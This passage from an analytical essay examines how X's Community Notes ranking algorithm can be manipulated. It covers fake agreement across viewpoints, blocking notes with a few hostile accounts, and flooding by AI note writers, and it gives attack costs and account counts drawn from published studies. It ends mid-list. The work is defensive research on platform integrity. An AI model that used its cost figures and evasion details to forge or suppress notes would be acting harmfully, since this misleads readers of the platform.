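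The algorithm requires support that the raters' viewpoints do not explain. That support can come from opposed camps, but also from people with no marked side. Viewpoint explains none of the support from raters with a viewpoint factor of zero, so they contribute exactly as much as the same number of partisans split evenly between the two sides. For example, twenty average raters at zero give a note an intercept of 0.46, the same as ten at +0.4 and ten at −0.4.

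This matters because the algorithm can discount only shared interests that follow the one divide it has inferred, and an operator's aims may not follow that divide. A party activist's accounts may well vote like partisans on everything, but a company that wants to keep critical notes off its advertisements has no partisan side to take, and its accounts' voting records might place them anywhere on the scale.

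A rater's viewpoint factor comes entirely from the ratings the account has cast. The account's owner chooses those ratings, and the algorithm cannot check whether anyone holds the views they imply. Still, to forge unexplained support, an operator needs to know how ratings translate into factors, which is more demanding than buying accounts and voting the same way with each. Selvam and colleagues agree that this makes bridging harder to manipulate than a simple vote, though their simulations show that synthetic consensus is possible. Bridging therefore resists many copies of one partisan, but this argument does not show how well it resists an operator whose accounts rate differently from one another.

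### Whether the symmetry theorems apply

Bridging is a symmetric rule. If two raters swapped names but kept their own rating histories, every note would keep its score. According to the Community Notes documentation, the algorithm gives more weight to contributors who are good at identifying notes that people with different points of view will find helpful. The rule is still symmetric, because this extra weight depends on an account's rating history, not on who owns it. An account cannot earn the weight by copying verdicts that are already known, since in general only ratings cast before a note first leaves Needs More Ratings count towards it.

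The core model is not Sybil-proof, as a small example shows. Suppose thirteen average raters have rated a note helpful, seven with a viewpoint factor of +0.4 and six with −0.4. The note's intercept is 0.39, just below the 0.40 needed for Helpful status. One more helpful rating from an account at −0.4 raises it to 0.402. If one of the thirteen raters can supply that rating from a second account, that person gains by using it to get the note over the threshold.

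The idea of copying in Cheng and Friedman's proof applies here, although the impossibility results for symmetric rules do not carry over directly. Cheng and Friedman's theorem is about reputation scores that accounts receive from one another's statements of trust, and Conitzer's is about votes on one decision by voters with no history. A scoring rule that uses only ratings and ignores names cannot tell whether a note's support comes from twenty genuine raters from both sides or from one operator's twenty accounts with exactly the same rating histories. It must give the note the same score in both cases, so if the genuine raters' support would make the note Helpful, the operator's would too.

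A bridging formula that is symmetric and uses only ratings therefore cannot be made fully secure. Bridging's resistance to Sybil attacks depends on how hard it is for an operator to acquire varied rating histories, and on evidence from outside the ratings, such as phone numbers or login records.

Bridging also doesn't guarantee a limit on how far a given number of accounts can move a note's score. Laprevotte, citing earlier work, notes that no one has formally characterised what bridging-based ranking guarantees. Selvam and colleagues derive a formula for how far one more rating moves a note's intercept, but the result depends on the new rater's position and the existing ratings. One account may decide whether a note is shown if its intercept is 0.39, just below the threshold, but a thousand accounts from one side cannot rescue a note that ten people on the other side reject. Tournesol's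 method, a median pulled towards a default value, ignores who usually agrees with whom but guarantees that k accounts can move any score by at most a known amount.

### What the viewpoint factor captures in thirteen countries

Agreement across the scale would mean little if the scale measured something trivial. Wojcik and colleagues developed the algorithm on a small American pilot, in which 7,544 people rated notes during the first 45 weeks. When they showed notes to representative samples of Twitter users, the notes the algorithm selected appealed more broadly across declared political affiliations than those the supermajority rule selected. That was good evidence that the scale measures something meaningful in the United States, where researchers usually describe online politics with a single left–right scale. In other countries, parties may also divide over religion, region or the standing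 of the political elite.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, tested the scale in thirteen countries, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Mexico. They ran the model themselves, starting from the 1.88 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had published by March 2025. Their results match X's decisions well. About 92 percent of the time, a random note that X had marked Helpful has a higher intercept than a random note that it had not.

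To measure politics independently of the ratings, they looked at which members of parliament X users follow. People who follow the same politicians are close together on a map, and the map's main axis shows the strongest division in that country's politics on X. They then used a survey of experts on political parties to relate positions on the map to left and right, and to attitudes towards elites and institutions.

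For each country, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured how well the position of a post's author on the main axis predicted whether notes on the post had a positive or negative viewpoint factor. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, the average was 0.81, ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In the United States, 95 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and almost the same share of notes on posts by Democrats had a positive one. The contributors' own factors correlated at 0.74 with independent ratings of the political bias of the news outlets those contributors cited.

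In every country, the scale lies close to the main local political divide, though it isn't always purely left–right. In Japan and Brazil, for instance, it also reflects attitudes towards elites. Bridging therefore measures agreement between people who differ politically, and a bloc of accounts that behaved like ordinary partisans would end up on one side of the scale in any country.

The same property keeps notes on divisive subjects off the site. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same period, from a month before each vote to a week after.

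| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached Helpful status far more often, at 39 percent. By contrast, only about 3 percent of Elon Musk's posts with proposed notes received a Helpful one, and for Kamala Harris's campaign account the share was below 0.1 percent. These two figures are probably too low, because they leave out deleted posts, and people are more likely to delete a post once it carries a Helpful note.

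The comparison doesn't show how many of the missing notes were accurate. Election notes may be worse on average, because more people write them to make the other side look bad. Notes that cite professional fact-checkers offer a rough control, since their sources are more likely to be sound. In the United States, only 21 percent of these became Helpful, though that is well above the average. Some of the rest were surely poor notes or had too few ratings, but the figure fits Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's conclusion that bridging withholds many notes that are correct but divisive.

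X could show more such notes by lowering the threshold or weakening the penalties, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti stress that both settings are choices. Either change would also make one-sided votes more effective. If the threshold were 0.35 instead of 0.40, about 105 unopposed accounts at +0.4 could raise a note's intercept enough to meet it. Of the two main conditions, only the limit on the note's viewpoint factor would then still prevent X from showing it.

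## Faking agreement across viewpoints

Extra votes from one side of the viewpoint scale do little to help a note, but a few accounts spread along the scale can help it much more, because their joint approval looks like the agreement between opponents that bridging rewards. When one operator's accounts fake this agreement, the result is a synthetic consensus.

In a paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Selvam and colleagues measured how easily this could happen. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI. The other three are at Stanford University, including the lead author, who was an intern on the Community Notes team. X has little to gain from exaggerating a weakness in its own system, so the measurements of that weakness are fairly credible in that respect. However, X does have an interest in the conclusion that its safeguards deal with the problem.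 All the experiments ran on a copy of the public data, and none changed a note on the live site.

### What the viewpoint factor records

The algorithm infers an account's viewpoint factor from its past ratings, so the factor reflects the user's beliefs only if those ratings do. For most volunteers, the ratings are a fair guide, since few people would spend months rating against their own views, but an operator might do so.

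This weakness comes from how the estimator works, not from a software bug. Adding a second viewpoint factor wouldn't remove it, because an account's position on that factor would also come from its ratings. Asking raters to declare a party wouldn't remove it either, because the declarations would be unverified too.

Selvam and colleagues tested whether one operator's accounts could occupy different positions by adding 100 artificial accounts, each with 100 ratings, to the data and running the model. The model placed these accounts at points from about −0.4 to +0.4, a range that includes many genuine raters on both sides.

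Such an attack is more practical because Community Notes contributors choose which notes they rate, and because X publishes its code and all the ratings, with a 48-hour delay. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Jay Baxter, one of the xAI authors, recalls that this openness was a reason not to rely on a simple tally. Bridging was partly meant to defend a system that anyone could inspect. The published code and ratings also let the Stanford researchers examine how well bridging provides that defence.

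Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model pulls a new rater's viewpoint factor towards zero until that person has submitted enough ratings. Without this pull, a couple of ratings could place a newcomer at one end of the scale. But it also means that the model treats a new account much like a neutral rater.

### How many ratings are enough

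Selvam and colleagues used X's public data from 29 January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. About 60 percent of the ratings called the note helpful, but only 7.9 percent of the notes had Helpful status. Another 4 percent were Not Helpful, and the rest needed more ratings.

Their measure, the manipulation resistance score, is the smallest number of added ratings that would lift a note's intercept above 0.40. An account can rate a note only once, so the score is also the number of accounts required. They calculated it for notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. They assumed that nobody else would rate the note in the meantime. They approximated the minimum by adding ratings one at a time, so the true number may be lower.

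The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could lift over the threshold. The rows overlap because each includes all notes below the given intercept.

| Notes with an intercept below | Accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Accounts between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the Not Helpful threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
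| 0.40 (the Helpful threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Notes that raters have clearly rejected are almost all safe from an attack of this size, but the risk rises quickly for notes rated above them. The attack could move 1.0 percent of the lowest quarter and 10.7 percent of the lower half, which implies about 20 percent of the second quarter. Notes with more existing ratings are generally harder to move, but some with many ratings and an intercept between 0.2 and 0.4 still needed fewer than ten added ratings.

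Giving the accounts access to the whole scale helps the attack only modestly, so just keeping them away from the extremes would do little to stop it. Small errors in the accounts' positions also have little effect. When Selvam and colleagues randomly moved the accounts by up to 0.15, the attack needed at most one more rating in 99 percent of cases.

The paper calls the notes below the median "lower quality", but a low intercept doesn't mean that a note is false. Too few people may have rated it, or its support may come from one side. An operator who lifted a note from 0.38 to 0.40 might only be speeding up what honest raters would have done. The 31.6 percent therefore measures how many decisions a small group could change, and nobody has counted how many of those notes were misleading.

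Laprevotte found similar results in an independent test that rebuilt the core scorer and simulated attacks on 10,000 pending notes. An attacker with up to five accounts could promote 2 to 4 percent of the notes, depending on whether the accounts were new or established. Up to ten accounts could promote 18 to 32 percent, and up to twenty could promote about two thirds. The rebuilt scorer requires a minimum level of net support before it publishes a note, which may explain the jump between five and ten accounts.

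These figures are also rough. At X's settings, the rebuilt scorer passed only about 60 percent of the notes that X's core model had published. The simulation also let new accounts choose their side of the scale, which favours the attacker. Still, two groups using data from different years found that about ten accounts could change the outcome for a substantial share of pending notes.

An operator with twenty AI writers and no rater accounts cannot cast any of these ratings.

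### Ratings that move the score the wrong way

Under bridging, a Not Helpful rating can sometimes raise a note's intercept, as Selvam and colleagues prove, just as a helpful rating from a strong partisan can slightly lower it. The score is therefore not monotone, whereas under majority rule a vote against a note can only hurt it.

A new low rating can raise a note's intercept, which is the height of a fitted line at the middle of the viewpoint scale. The rating pulls the line down near the rater's own position, but it can also tilt the line, and in some configurations the tilt raises the middle.

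Selvam and colleagues consider the effect rare and undesirable. It makes the system harder to explain, since an honest rater who objects to a note may improve its chances. A search for suspicious approval could also miss part of a coordinated attack, because some of the ratings that helped the note would look like opposition.

Laprevotte proposes a rule that avoids half of this problem. It publishes a note if the evidence from raters is at least as strong as it was for five notes that X has already published. The evidence must be at least as strong on all eight measures, which include support and opposition on each side of the scale. If the raters' estimated leanings stay fixed, another supporting rating can never cause an accepted note to be rejected. The guarantee doesn't cover opposing ratings.

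The new rule makes promotion easier because notes no longer have to wait for a large volume of ratings. If X used the rule alongside the core model, five established accounts could promote 17.7 percent of pending notes, compared with 4.0 percent under the core model alone. With twenty accounts, the gap narrows to 69.3 versus 66.5 percent.

An optional margin limits the damage a few ratings can do. With a margin of two, the new rule accepts a note only if it would still qualify after losing its two strongest supporting ratings. Laprevotte proves that adding one or two non-opposing ratings to a note that fails the rule without the margin cannot make it pass the rule with the margin, but one or two ratings can still make a note pass if it fails only because of the margin. The margin also reduces the number of notes the rule adds to those X published in the test period from 35,945 to 10,141.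 The proof assumes that an operator cannot change how the system classifies its accounts, but synthetic consensus is possible because operators can do this.

### What one note would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of promoting a single note as

C = cₘ + nᵥ·nₐ·cₐ + nᵥ·cᵥ.

Here cₘ is the one-time cost of analysing the public data, cₐ is the cost of an account, and cᵥ is the cost of casting a rating. The attack needs nᵥ ratings that count, and the operator must hold nₐ accounts for each one. The formula is simple so that X can see which costs a defence might raise.

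| Term | Estimate | What would raise it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis, cₘ | About $0 | Withholding the public data | Outsiders could no longer check the system |
| Account, cₐ | $3 a month | Older accounts or stricter phone checks | Some honest contributors could not join |
| Casting a rating, cᵥ | $0.05 | Tests that block automated ratings | Honest rating would slow down |
| Ratings needed, nᵥ | 10 | A higher threshold or a larger minimum number of ratings | Good notes would appear later or not at all |
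| Accounts per rating, nₐ | 1 | Checking notes against raters chosen at random | X must get enough of those raters to respond |

The analysis would cost less than $20 in computing, which free allowances would cover. An account's main expense is a cheap American prepaid phone plan. The plan costs far more than a ten-cent verification code, but X requires a number from a trusted carrier, which may exclude many of the numbers sold in bulk. The five cents for casting a rating covers ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage.

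Ten accounts therefore cost $30 and ten ratings cost $0.50, for a total of $30.50. Accounts make up more than 98 percent of it.

This leaves out some of the preparation. The simulated accounts had each made 100 earlier ratings, and at five cents per rating, that would add $50 for ten accounts. Accounts must also be at least six months old. If the operator paid for the phone plans throughout that time, the plans would cost $180 instead of $30, bringing the total to about $230, which is still very little for a company or a political campaign.

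The estimate could also be too high because it assigns the full price of the accounts to one note. If the same ten accounts promoted thirty notes in a month, each note would cost only $1.50. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not simulate it. They expect reuse to make the accounts easier to detect, which would increase the risk of losing them.

The model assigns no value to an account's reputation, on the grounds that contributors appear under aliases and an operator can discard an account after use. But an account that has passed the six-month minimum and built up a rating history takes time to replace, so an operator who loses ten such accounts loses more than the price of a month's phone bill.

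### Safeguards around the core model

The measurements above concern the core model, and X has added several checks to it. Selvam and colleagues discuss how these checks would affect an attack but don't report how many ratings an attacker would need to get past them.

**Correlated-rater detection** looks for accounts whose ratings match too closely. X can drop the suspicious ratings or recalculate a note's score without them to see how much it changes. This check is most relevant to synthetic consensus, because an operator's accounts may disagree on most notes but must agree on each target note. Agreement on one note reveals little, but the pattern becomes easier to see if the same accounts keep agreeing on notes that matter to the operator.

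In May 2025 X extended the check to coordination between note writers and raters, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). This helps against an operator who has both AI writers and rater accounts, since the raters would repeatedly support the same writers. X said the check "works entirely on open and public data". Outsiders can therefore verify it, but operators can also study it, and it does not use private evidence such as shared devices.

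X recalculates a note's intercept without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and if the intercept then falls too low, the note must collect more ratings. Among 1.4 million participants, 0.1 percent would be about 1,400 accounts, or fewer if X counts only those that rate regularly. The check limits operators who use the same accounts heavily, but it would not exclude twenty accounts that rate only occasionally.

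There is reason to run this check even without Sybil accounts. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of users cast a disproportionate share of the public ratings from 2021 to 2025. These users were also selective about what they rated and considerably more polarised than other contributors.

The **minimum support from both sides** rule requires at least four helpful ratings from raters with positive factors and four from raters with negative factors, and sometimes more. It blocks notes whose supporters all lean mildly the same way, which the core formula can accept. It does little to stop synthetic consensus, because an operator with accounts on both sides can meet the requirement with at most a few additional ratings.

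**Filters based on reasons** use the tags that raters can add to explain a rating. If many raters mark a note's sources as missing or unreliable, for example, X raises the required intercept from 0.40 to 0.50. Honest critics can thus make a note harder to promote, whatever viewpoint X infers for them.

X could also weight raters differently. In the basic model, all raters count equally towards a note's intercept once viewpoint is accounted for. Goyal and colleagues add a number for each rater that measures how well their ratings track note quality, as estimated from everyone's ratings. A rater whose ratings show no connection with that estimate has little influence.

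The model was tested on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 American election. On notes with many ratings, it needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. In simulated attacks on notes from the opposing side, those notes' scores also moved much less than under the standard model.

Those attackers behaved like partisans, though, and faking agreement across viewpoints requires accounts that don't. The model's standard of quality comes from the ratings themselves, so accounts that rated sensibly for months could gain more influence than the average volunteer and then use it on a target. Goyal and colleagues' theoretical argument covers only naive attacks.

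### Ratings from people X selects

The safeguards described so far look for something odd in the ratings or the accounts behind them. Population-sample filtering instead takes away the operator's choice of which notes to rate. Selvam and colleagues developed it as part of their study, and X deployed it before they published.

Anyone can still rate any note, but X also chooses some contributors and asks them to rate particular notes. An operator can't make X choose its accounts. X marks these contributors' ratings as "population_sampled" in the public data, and the algorithm calculates a second score for the note from these ratings alone. If the two scores differ by more than a set margin, the note cannot become Helpful.

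Suppose each account has a 1 percent chance of being in the sample for a given note. The operator then needs 100 accounts on average for each rating it wants on that note, so nₐ rises from 1 to 100. Ten ratings require about 1,000 accounts, which raises the estimated cost from $30.50 to $3,000.50. But 1,000 accounts would supply ten or more of the sampled ratings only about 54 percent of the time. The operator would need nearly 1,600 accounts to be 95 percent sure of getting at least ten.

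Twenty rater accounts would have almost no influence under these conditions, because none of them would be sampled on about 82 percent of notes.

The 1 percent rate is illustrative, and X's actual rate may differ. The factor of 100 also assumes that every eligible account is equally likely to receive an invitation and to answer it. If X mostly invited active contributors, or if an operator's accounts always answered while most people did not, the operator would need fewer accounts. It might also need fewer than ten sampled ratings, because it only has to bring the second score close enough to the first.

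The filter also needs enough solicited ratings to produce a meaningful second score, and these may be scarce. Laprevotte compared two sets of about 11,500 notes that X had not published but that more permissive rules would have published. Only 5.5 percent of the notes in one set and 28.8 percent in the other had at least three helpful or not helpful ratings from sampled raters. X may collect more ratings for notes that are close to publication, so these figures don't show how often the filter lacks data for those notes. With only three ratings, one account in the sample could change the result considerably.

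Contributors who find a note on their own have usually seen the post in their feed, and Laprevotte notes that they may already have opinions about its subject. Soliciting ratings from a random sample of contributors reduces this bias as well as the influence of coordinated accounts. Unlike identity checks, it doesn't require honest contributors to prove who they are.

Selvam and colleagues give no figures for how many notes the filter has blocked, how many of those were honest, or how far it raised the manipulation resistance score. The argument for the filter is strong, but evidence that it works at X's actual sampling rate is still missing. Meta also uses matrix factorisation, but its system is closed source, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it has a similar filter.

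### After the note becomes visible

The simulations stop when a note's intercept passes 0.40. On X, the note then enters a holding period of 30 to 60 minutes before its new status appears, which gives other contributors time to rate it. Many more people see the note once it is public, and Selvam and colleagues expect a poor one to attract unfavourable ratings and perhaps lose its status, so the operator would have to keep adding support.

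Such reversals do happen, and Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) point out that even accurate notes can lose visibility as new ratings arrive. Other raters' reactions would therefore make a false note harder to keep visible. But they wouldn't undo its effect on people who had already read it, and an operator trying to influence the first hours of a news story might not need the note to last.

X has also changed its scoring since January 2025, the date of the main study's data. Neither Selvam and colleagues nor Laprevotte simulated an attack on the Gaussian scorer, the later model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. An attacker could therefore need fewer accounts, unless the other safeguards compensate.

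Researchers could run more of X's published code on artificial ratings, including attacks that reuse the same accounts for months. Public data cannot show how contributors would react to a false note that had just appeared under a popular post. An outside team could not test this on the live site either, because X's rules forbid coordinated manipulation. X could test it, for instance by trying forged support in a closed group of volunteers.

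## Blocking notes with a few hostile raters

An operator can also use rater accounts to keep a note off the site, or to remove it after it has appeared. This is easier than getting a note shown, because a note needs support from both sides of the viewpoint scale and an attacker only has to reduce that support on one side. The accounts can all act like ordinary partisans who rate the other side's notes not helpful, so they don't need to fake a range of viewpoints.

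Any rule that requires broad agreement for a change is vulnerable to blocking by a few hostile participants. Under the raised voting threshold that Shahaf and colleagues proposed, for example, Sybil accounts could not force changes through but could still block them.

The line-fitting example gives a rough idea of how many hostile ratings can block a note on Community Notes. Suppose average raters, half at +0.4 and half at −0.4, all rate a note helpful. An operator then adds "not helpful" ratings from average accounts, all at −0.4. The table shows how many of these ratings are needed to bring the note's intercept below 0.40 under X's scaling of the penalties.

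| Genuine ratings, all helpful | Intercept before the attack | Hostile ratings needed | Hostile share of the note's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 1 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.46 | 3 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 42 | 30% |
| 200 | 0.63 | 95 | 32% |

If a note has many ratings, the operator needs about as many accounts as the note has supporters on that one side. By contrast, a thousand accounts at +0.4 could not rescue a note that ten raters at −0.4 had rejected. Spreading the hostile accounts evenly over both sides would lower the 42 in the third row to 31, so faking viewpoints helps a little but isn't necessary. Most real notes also have some genuine critics, so they start closer to the threshold.

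In Selvam and colleagues' cost model, three accounts would cost about $9 for a month, compared with $30 for the ten needed to promote a note. Of the safeguards they list, detecting correlated raters is the most likely to help a note under attack, because it can discard hostile ratings. Most of the others add conditions for Helpful status, so they cannot restore a blocked note.

### What simulated hostile raters achieved

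Public data cannot show how often the algorithm is wrong, because nobody knows for certain which notes deserve to appear. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore ran simulated ratings through X's open code. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint, and each of 10,750 raters a true leniency and a true viewpoint. The raters cast about 1.84 million ratings, spread across notes as unevenly as on X and with X's mix of about 60 percent helpful and 37 percent not helpful. A note counted as truly helpful if its true values met the two main conditions for Helpful status.

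Comparing these true values with the algorithm's decisions gives four error rates.

| Error rate | Definition | With no hostile raters or other bias | When hostile raters break the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that the algorithm withholds | Roughly 30–40% | 100% |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | Roughly 30–40% | 100% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that the algorithm publishes | Below about 20% | Almost unchanged |
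| Waste | Share of withheld notes that are helpful | Below about 20% | Somewhat higher |

The pollution rate is 100 percent because the helpful notes are gone and only unhelpful ones remain on display. The algorithm publishes about as many unhelpful notes as before, as the low infiltration rate shows.

The errors without hostile raters are also less serious than they appear, because many of the unhelpful notes only just miss the standard, and published notes were on average about 1 percent less helpful than a perfect selection would have been. Much of the suppression probably comes from sparse ratings. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes in a smaller test, the algorithm withheld only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones. Honest raters can also cause heavy suppression, which rose above 80 percent when they differed greatly in leniency.

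Truong and colleagues then made some of the raters hostile. In the first version, these raters didn't coordinate. They rated unhelpful notes honestly but rated helpful notes as if they were unhelpful. The system broke down completely when about 12 percent of raters always did this, or when more than 20 percent did it about 70 percent of the time.

In the second version, the hostile raters all rate down only helpful notes from the same side of the viewpoint scale. The attack began to affect these notes when about 5 percent of raters were hostile. At about 20 percent, the algorithm withheld every helpful note from the targeted side, and the share of all notes it published from that side fell from around 20 percent to around 1 percent. Notes from the other side were almost unaffected, so hostile raters could silence corrections to one party's posts while the programme seemed to work normally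 for the other's.

Bias among the honest raters makes the attack easier. Hostile raters had to make up between 5 and 19 percent of all raters to suppress 90 percent of the targeted helpful notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side.

### Why the reliability filter fails

X's code filters out unreliable raters. It compares each rater's ratings with the statuses the notes received. If fewer than two thirds match, it drops all of that rater's ratings and scores the notes again.

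The filter is therefore circular, like contributors' rating scores. Once there are enough hostile raters to block good notes, their ratings match the notes' statuses, and the honest raters who supported those notes may look unreliable instead. In the simulations without coordination, the filter caught nearly all hostile raters when they made up less than about 10 percent of all raters, but stopped catching them at about 12 percent. When hostile raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest, even when it also removed many hostile raters.

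Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the failure of this filter, but the error rates were much the same when they switched it off, which suggests that the system would have collapsed anyway. Enough hostile ratings keep a good note's intercept below 0.40, whether or not a filter later penalizes the raters.

They suggest looking instead for raters who consistently undervalue published notes, or for a sudden drop in the number of notes published on one side. To detect such a drop, X has to know which side each note belongs to. The algorithm's estimates of this became less accurate during the simulated attack, so X would need a way to classify notes that doesn't rely on those estimates.

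Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings track note quality. They acknowledge that this has a related weakness, because a coordinated group can shift the quality estimates that the model uses to weight every rater.

### How much the thresholds say about X

Some assumptions make the simulated attackers stronger than real ones. The simulated attackers always know which notes are truly helpful, and their viewpoints can fall anywhere on the scale, whereas a real partisan group would mostly fall on one side. The tests also leave out safeguards such as correlated-rater detection, which might flag thousands of accounts rating down the same notes.

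Other assumptions favour the algorithm. The simulated honest raters fit its model exactly, with a single political divide, but real raters fit it less neatly. X's data also can't show which version of the simulation is closest to reality, because very different levels of polarisation can produce the same overall mix of ratings. The range of 5 to 19 percent therefore can't be narrowed much.

A small group could not reach the thresholds, because they are shares of all raters. Five percent of the 1.4 million participants would be about 70,000 accounts, and 20 percent would be about 280,000. Only an operation on the scale of the 200,000-account bot farm that X reported could come close, and it would have to get most of its accounts admitted as contributors.

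How much each person rates matters as well as the number of raters, since some people rate far more than others. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20 percent of raters cast 80 percent of the ratings. When they reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes lost that status. They had switched off the rule that locks a note's status after two weeks, so many of these notes would have kept it on the live site. The test also removed ratings instead of adding hostile ones, but it shows that ten very active accounts can affect thousands of notes.

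A small group can also concentrate on a single note, without having to shift the general consensus. Five accounts are a negligible share of 1.4 million, but they would cast a third of the ratings on a note that ten other people had rated. The reliability filter tolerates one mismatch in three, so it may never catch accounts that rate most notes accurately and a few strategically.

Goyal and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on real ratings from 2024. They formed groups of 10 to 80 existing raters from one side of the scale and had each group rate down well-regarded notes from the other side. Each note had at least 200 ratings. Under the standard model, groups of 10 typically shifted the notes' scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, and groups of 80 by almost 0.6. Their own model reduced the mean squared shift by 8 to 39 percent. They don't report how many notes would have lost Helpful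 status, but a shift of 0.3 standard deviations could be enough for a note close to the threshold to lose it.

### Five accounts in the 2024 British election

The news site Indicator uncovered an apparent attempt to manipulate Community Notes for political ends, which it thinks may be the first on record. During the 2024 UK general election, five accounts worked to keep notes off 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. The group rated down 97 percent of the corrective notes on these posts. It also wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes with identical wording.

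The corrective notes lost their Helpful status more often than usual. The group didn't succeed every time, and Indicator acknowledges that some of the group's arguments were correct, so readers didn't lose out every time a note disappeared.

Nobody has established who ran the accounts. The identical wording could have come from one operator running a Sybil attack or from five like-minded people colluding. Neither X nor the Conservative and Labour press offices responded to Indicator.

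It is also unclear how many of the notes would have disappeared anyway. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that became visible between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2 percent of them later lost Helpful status. The odds of losing it were about 18 percent higher for notes on political posts, and also higher when the post's author was verified or had many followers. A prime minister's posts fit all three descriptions. But notes on posts by right-leaning authors were less likely to disappear.

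The notes in that study averaged 183 ratings each, and five accounts would supply less than 3 percent of that number. In the line-fitting example, five hostile ratings can block an otherwise unanimously supported note only if it has no more than about 26 other ratings. The British group could therefore have blocked notes that were new or close to the threshold, but it probably needed help from other critics to block the rest.

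Chuai and colleagues found that a note attracts about 39 percent more ratings as soon as it becomes visible. Raters who usually agree with its writer become more supportive, and those who usually disagree become more hostile. The raters who usually disagree cast only 7.9 percent of the ratings in the four hours before and after a note appeared. Leaving out their ratings raised scores more for notes that later disappeared than for notes that stayed up.

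Removing mostly negative ratings is bound to raise a note's score, so the increase isn't evidence that the critics were wrong. The data also can't be used to tell a coordinated campaign from people who each dislike a note for their own reasons. But the result does show that a small minority of a note's raters can have a large effect on whether it stays visible.

X has not publicly answered the simulations in any detail. The closest thing to a response is a paper by Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes. They describe the study by Truong and colleagues as concurrent work on error rates and don't dispute its thresholds. They also note that their own method for promoting a note can be reversed to demote one that is already Helpful, but the defence they developed with X targets promotion.

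### When ordinary disagreement is enough

In June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated his rivals' totals a minute before his, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals.

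*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) counts 60 proposed notes on 29 posts containing the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly explained that the claim was false, and many linked to the official results. None became Helpful. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters were deadlocked. DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can block a basic fact-check.

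She found no evidence of coordination, and blocking a note doesn't require it. If enough genuine partisans reject a note, a hostile operator needs to do little to block it. An operator who joined in would also be hard to notice, because its accounts would look like those of a few more partisans.

The same uncertainty applies to broader counts of missing notes. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had found no note on 93.1 percent of the false posts it examined about the American midterm elections. X's public data can show whether a post lacked a proposed note, enough ratings or agreement among the raters. X would have to check private evidence, such as shared devices and login records, to find out whether one person controlled several of the objecting accounts.

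## Flooding by writing: quotas and scarce rater attention

An operator who has AI writers but no rater accounts can't change a note's score, but every note they submit takes up some of the volunteer raters' time. Flooding means submitting more notes than raters can judge. It doesn't require false ratings, and the notes may be accurate. It can also be unintentional, since twenty well-meant AI writers can use up as much attention as twenty hostile ones.

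Rater attention was already scarce before AI writers arrived. A note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, and most notes never get that far. In October 2026, 88 percent of all notes were at Needs More Ratings, a share that had been fairly stable for three years (DiResta and two colleagues at Indicator, *Briefing*, 2026).

Notes compete mainly with other notes on the same post, and earlier notes have an advantage. Li and Bakker studied posts that had notes from both their AI writer and people. People had written first in 66 percent of cases, and the median human note on posts in the trial received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. Li and Bakker found no such gap when both kinds of note appeared at about the same time. An operator that submits early on many popular posts could therefore take ratings away from other writers, while notes on posts that hardly anyone sees take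 up little of raters' attention.

A note can also do harm without being approved. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated MSNBC's footage of a large protest in Boston to 2017. The note never became public, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that has since disappeared.

### Fifty trial notes

A new AI writer first has to write trial notes, which raters never see. X then runs three automatic tests on the latest 50, as Miller and colleagues explain:

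1. **Working links.** At least 95 percent of the notes must have links that lead to a working page, so two of the 50 may fail.
2. **No abuse.** A classifier must find at least 98 percent of the notes free of harassment and abuse, so one may fail.
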